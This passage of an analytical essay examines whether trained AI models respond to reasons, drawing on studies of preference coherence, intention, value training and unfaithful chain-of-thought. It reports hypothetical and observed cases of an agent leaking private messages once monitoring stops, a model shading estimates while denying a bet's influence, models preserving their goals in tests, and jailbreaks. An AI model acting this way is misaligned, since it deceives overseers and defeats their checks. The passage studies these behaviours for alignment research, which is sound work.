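Sarma says that this holds whatever a system's size or ability. But the training algorithm, not the model, raises the score. The archive's model need not calculate a score when it drafts an entry, and may not represent one at all. A process that compares everything on a single scale can produce something that never makes such comparisons. If every entry with an invented date got a low score, training might produce a model that never invents dates, whatever the user wants. Sarma would call this a trained disposition that enough pressure could overcome, and cites the success of "jailbreaks", prompts that get models to do what their developers trained them to refuse. Jailbreaks show that many trained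 refusals are unreliable, but people also break under pressure, and we don't infer that they never recognised any limits.

The argument also sets a higher standard than responding to reasons requires. Other considerations can outweigh most reasons, and responding to those reasons includes weighing them. Some reasons may work as limits, like those Raz calls exclusionary. A system that could not recognise these might still respond to reasons that can be outweighed.

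In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) also think that training turns norms into prices, but they draw a more careful conclusion. They compare a system that always follows a norm with one that follows it only when it estimates that its behaviour will be scored. An email agent of the second kind might keep private messages private while someone reviews its traffic, then forward a few to speed up a negotiation once the reviews stop. Every training episode is scored, so the two systems behave alike in training and get the same scores. No adjustment based on those scores can therefore favour one over the other. Hidden tests don't solve the problem, because they are scored too.

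Baum and colleagues argue that developers can't tell from scored behaviour whether training has produced the agent that cheats. They don't claim that it usually does. Which of the two agents results depends on things like the network's architecture and its earlier training, and they leave open which agent these favour. The archivists face the same problem when they check whether their model treats a norm as a reason, for example whether it cares about misleading readers. Looking inside the system might help, but Baum and colleagues warn that researchers often check their methods for doing this against observed behaviour, which brings the problem back.

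Baum and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to demand that AI systems internalise norms, partly because nobody could check whether they had. David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep agreements even when nobody would notice a breach, but his argument requires that other people can often read a person's dispositions and that they exclude cheats from future cooperation. Baum and colleagues think trained systems meet neither condition. They also note that when we trust a person's moral judgement, we let her make exceptions and give her the final say over what she does. They see no reason to give an AI system that authority by default. For the most important prohibitions, they would rather make violations impossible, for instance by having a separate mechanism block the forwarding of private messages.

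This seems sensible for actions that developers can list in advance, but it doesn't show that systems lack reasons, or that it never matters whether they respond to them. Baum and colleagues accept that some norms, such as those against misleading framing, need case-by-case interpretation, and that following them may require something like a good disposition. An entry can mislead readers even if every date in it is correct, and no list of forbidden actions will cover every way of misleading them.

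### Building reasons into the design

Developers could also try to give systems better access to the reasons behind what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual practice of treating human preferences as basic. Many systems infer preferences from people's choices by assuming that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × *U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Under this assumption, a reader who gives a short entry a utility of 2 and a long one a utility of 1 will choose the short entry about 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and half the time if β is 0.

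This formula can predict a reader's choices without capturing why she makes them. Suppose one reader prefers short entries because she is in a hurry, and another because the long ones have been full of mistakes. They have made the same choices so far, so the formula gives them the same utilities. If the archivists correct the mistakes, only the second reader loses her reason to prefer short entries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that standard utility theory does not explain how. This is close to Dancy's view that desires rest on reasons, but it concerns how people form preferences, not what they have reason to do.

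Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers should aim for an AI system to meet standards suited to its role, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards. A system could meet these standards because training had disposed it to, without treating any of them as reasons.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a design called GRACE that represents reasons more explicitly. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* starts from philosophical work on normative reasons, including Dancy's. They object that most systems pursue goals and follow norms within a single trained network, where nobody can inspect or challenge the grounds for a decision. GRACE divides the work among three parts. A Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible, a Decision-Making Module chooses the most useful action of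 those types, and a Guard blocks any action that isn't of a permissible type.

The Moral Module contains rules that link kinds of facts to types of action, and priorities that settle some conflicts between the rules. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist. One rule requires it to protect private information, and a higher-priority rule requires it to respect a patient's expressed wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The privacy rule applies to his location, so the system does nothing. A human overseer then objects that it should have reported the danger because harm was foreseeable, and the module adds a rule that requires reporting foreseeable harm and takes priority over the privacy rule.

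Unlike the scores in ordinary training, the overseer's feedback includes a reason as well as a verdict. If the archivists' model worked like this, the archivists could add the rule that not knowing a date is a reason to leave it blank, and anyone who disagreed could see the rule and argue with it. Dancy himself might be wary of this use of reasons, because he argues that a fact that favours an action in one case may not favour it in another. Jahn and colleagues expect reasons to be more stable than that, but they allow one rule to override another when circumstances change.

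Jahn and colleagues do not claim that GRACE makes a system a moral agent, and Sarma argues that separating the modules is only a way of managing an instrument from outside. A rule can connect foreseeable harm with reporting it even if nothing in the system understands why harm matters. The archivists would know which considerations had determined what their model was allowed to do, but not whether the model treated any of them as a reason. Jahn and colleagues have so far illustrated the full design only with worked examples, alongside two small trial implementations, and it has not yet been properly evaluated.

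The design also leaves some decisions to the trained component. In a later version of the example, the patient asks the therapist not to intervene. The rules now support both reporting the danger and respecting his wish, without giving either priority. The Decision-Making Module has to choose, and its choice may depend on how serious the risk is, whether intervening would work and how each option would affect its own goal. The outcome for the patient then depends partly on an objective the module learned in training.

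## What experiments show about how AI systems hold their goals

Developers can test how a system holds an objective by changing the considerations behind it and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose the archive's model has learned to leave the date blank on undated letters. If it does so because an invented date would mislead readers, it should be more likely to invent one where nobody would be misled, for example on practice forms that the archivists will shred the same afternoon. It should also do well in cases its training never covered. For example, it should leave the author box blank on an unsigned letter, because an invented author would mislead readers as badly as an invented date. A model with only a tendency to leave date boxes empty would leave them empty on the practice forms too, and it might well invent an author.

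Such tests can show what drives a system's behaviour, but not that anything is a normative reason. A single positive result is weak evidence even of what drives the behaviour, since the model might have learned only that the word "practice" usually goes with full boxes. The evidence is stronger if the model's behaviour still follows the reason when the archivists vary the wording, the setting and the kind of harm.

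### A definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) made a test of this kind precise in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. On their basic definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

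Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 6. Burning the garage then brings him 10 − 6 = 4, and leaving it alone brings him 0. If he would get the money even without burning the garage, leaving it alone would be worth 10 and he would have no reason to burn it, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car would be destroyed even without the fire, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 to him and he would still prefer to burn it. So he doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows that he will. The full definition also covers agents who act for several outcomes at once, none of which would be enough by itself, and agents who aim at different outcomes in different circumstances.

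The archivists could use this idea to test whether their model records dates in order to inform readers. They would guarantee that readers will get the date even if the model leaves the box empty, and see whether the model still fills it in. But Ward and colleagues show that behaviour reliably reveals intentions only if the agent keeps choosing the best action when its circumstances change. A model that kept filling in dates might not be doing so to inform readers, or it might not have understood that the guarantee made this unnecessary.

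### Whether models' preferences are coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome a mean score μ and a variance σ², and predicts how often a model will choose *x* over *y*:

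P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A; this happened in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems as they get larger, and that some of these are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese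 life.

That last result may depend on how the researchers asked the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it answered on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. When the experimenters removed the midpoint, the unequal ranking came back. If someone had made Mara name a language on Sunday afternoon, she would have named one, but that wouldn't show she thought it was better. A model that gives the same answer every time it is forced to choose probably does have a preference, but the preference may be too slight to matter when the model can give a neutral answer.

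Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test that comes closer to measuring whether a model responds to reasons. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, every one with more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing than the last. They checked these sets, kept 100, and compared every version with the same 30 statements, twenty times each. A model that chooses an outcome for some good feature should choose it at least as often when there is more of that feature. A model that chooses the seven versions 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent of the time therefore passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48, below the fourth.

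On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the time, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 across 16 set-ups. When they compared two versions directly, though, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. Size mattered less than whether a model could reason before it answered. Reasoning raised the pass rate of the small GPT-5.4 Nano from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, while the full-sized GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time without it. But GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

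The pass rate is hard to interpret. A series that otherwise rises will fail if it has one small dip, and a model that ignores the differences between the versions will pass because its figures never fall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average figures hardly changed from one version to the next. The comparisons may have been so one-sided for this model that increasing the amount of good made no difference. Or the model may have been insensitive to how much good a statement described, as we would expect of a bare disposition.

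### Whether preferences affect what models do

A model could rank outcomes very consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, though not the most advanced ones. They first elicited rankings that predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of each model's further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high in one version of the task and low in the other. A panel of three language models judged the two pieces without knowing about the outcomes.

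In 8,400 such comparisons, the piece written for the preferred outcome did no better than chance, winning 51.2 per cent of the time excluding ties. The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to perform well, the resulting piece beat one written without it 76.8 per cent of the time. But pieces written with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives were no better than those written with nothing at stake.

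If wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, this is evidence that the rankings don't reveal desires. But the models might instead have preferences that they don't let affect their work. A conscientious translator, for example, would do equally good work whichever charity stood to gain, even if she much preferred one of them, and she would take more trouble if her client asked her to. This explanation fits less well with the results when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. The piece then won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no outcome at stake. However, the researchers picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this drop may have little to do with the models' own rankings.

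Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had found a similar pattern. Models' preferences affected their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off questions with those inferred from play in strategic games. The models seemed to give more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when answering the questions than when playing.

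Preferences seem to have more effect when a task leaves room for them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to choose one at random. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini models and some of Anthropic's Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a tool for choosing randomly. Even if people's own inclinations give them reasons, as Chang thinks, a model's preference for an activity gives a user no reason to take it up.

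### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Like the employer with an unnoticed bias, a model may give an explanation that leaves out the factor that decided its choice. Betley and colleagues tested for this by asking models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend in which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In a second version, the researchers swapped the causes. They set the threshold at the median estimate the model gave when no bet was mentioned, so a model that ignored the bet should give an estimate that favored the good cause about half the time.

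Betley and colleagues measured bias as 2 × (share of answers favouring the good cause − 0.5). Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90 per cent of their answers favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58 per cent. They warn against treating these scores as a ranking of models, partly because they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude. A low score could also mean that a model cares less about good causes, rather than that it is better at setting its values aside.

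The models also differed in their chain of thought, the working text they produce before answering. Qwen3.6, a Chinese model, often wrote that it should aim for a number that would help the good cause. Claude models often wrote that they would ignore the bet, then adjusted their assumptions until the estimate would send the money to the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots, wrote that 48 million was its honest answer, and finished at 36 million.

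A single run could end that way by chance, so the researchers compared whole sets of answers and calculated how many of the biased ones must have come with a denial. The share was large for Claude models. Companies often publish only summaries of chains of thought, but the researchers also examined the full text for Claude Opus 4.8 and found almost no acknowledgment of the bet's influence.

Betley and colleagues conclude that such a model is either unaware of what it is doing or aware and dishonest, but their experiment can't show which. If it is unaware, the good cause is merely an explanatory reason for its estimate, like the song that put Lisbon in Mara's head. If it is dishonest, the good cause is a motivating reason that it conceals. Qwen is an easier case because what it wrote about its aim matches the measured effect on its answers. So the archivists can't find out why their model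 left a date blank just by asking it.

Training may make models better at explaining themselves. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports on models that learned to explain their own behaviour while other training was changing that behaviour. They could accurately explain new behaviour even when their training had included no explanations of it, which suggests that a model can do more than repeat memorised explanations. But a model might, for example, accurately report that it goes along with users' mistaken opinions, yet not treat anything as a reason to do so.

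### Teaching the reasons for a value

If a model can learn the reasons for a value, it should apply the value more widely than a model that has seen only examples of good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training at Anthropic. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could achieve an assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

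In another set of examples, much less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test, which had cut the rate of misbehaviour to about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the original test, did almost nothing wrong in that test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

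We would expect this kind of generalisation from a model that had learned the reasons, but better explanations may not be the only cause. To produce the 3 per cent result, the researchers gave the model writing the examples extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the advice and its tone as well as the reasons given for it. A cleaner experiment would keep the assistant's actions the same and give sound explanations in one set of examples and irrelevant ones in another. If both sets worked equally well, we would have to doubt that the model was learning from the reasons.

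Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one test scenario, this reduced the rate of serious misbehaviour from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they weren't just learning to recite it. Anthropic is trying to teach its models reasons as well as rules. *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the research, says the company had already suggested, when discussing its constitution, that teaching principles might work better than showing examples alone.

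But if developers trained a model to agree with a document, its agreement is weak evidence that the document is right, because training on a worse document might have produced the same agreement. Its agreement is like the new member's vote to stay in Shemmer's community. The agreement may also be less settled than it seems, since Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude thinks and when they asked what "you" think. Developers could test whether the quality of the arguments matters by training a second model on equally long documents that defend a bad rule with bad arguments. If it agreed just as readily, its agreement would depend on how much it had read and not on how good the arguments were.

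### When the reason goes away

Mazeika and colleagues examined how models rank futures in which their own preferences have changed. Suppose a model gives one outcome a score of 2 and another a score of 0. The researchers counted a future in which it prefers the second outcome as a change of size 2. Larger models tended to rank bigger changes lower. A ranking like this would lead the cataloguing agent to keep its goal. But Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models resist changes to their values, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to doubt that a low ranking would affect behaviour. Still, models have acted to preserve themselves or their goals in some fictional test scenarios.

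Resisting change wouldn't show that a model held a goal for good reasons. A man with a pointless obsession might refuse treatment just as firmly as the father refuses the pill that would end his concern for his daughter. A goal's survival through further training doesn't show much either. The improvements from Anthropic's documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it gave the model no reason to abandon what it had learned.

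To find out, the archivists could train two copies of their model on the same entries, and explain to only one of them that invented dates mislead readers. They would then give both copies undated letters and a form with instructions to fill in every box. Some forms would include a note that the entry will be shredded unread, which removes the reason to leave the date blank. Others would also mention shredding, but only of the draft, after the entry has been printed in the catalogue, so the reason would still apply.

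Suppose the copy that got the explanation leaves 95 per cent of the dates blank on ordinary forms, 94 per cent when the catalogue will include the entry, and 30 per cent when nobody will read it. If the other copy leaves 95 per cent blank in all three cases, the explanation has probably taught the first copy to respond to the harm to readers. If both copies drop to 30 per cent whenever a form mentions shredding, they are responding to the word "shredding".

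The archivists' request to fill every box already competes with the model's goal of leaving dates blank, so they could vary how much harm a wrong date would do. A wrong date on an old shopping list would hardly matter, but one on a letter that a court will use to settle an inheritance could do real harm. If the model leaves dates blank for the sake of readers, it should be more willing to fill in the date on the shopping list. If it filled in dates only when the archivists repeated their request in capital letters, whatever the document was for, it would look much more like a model with a bare disposition.
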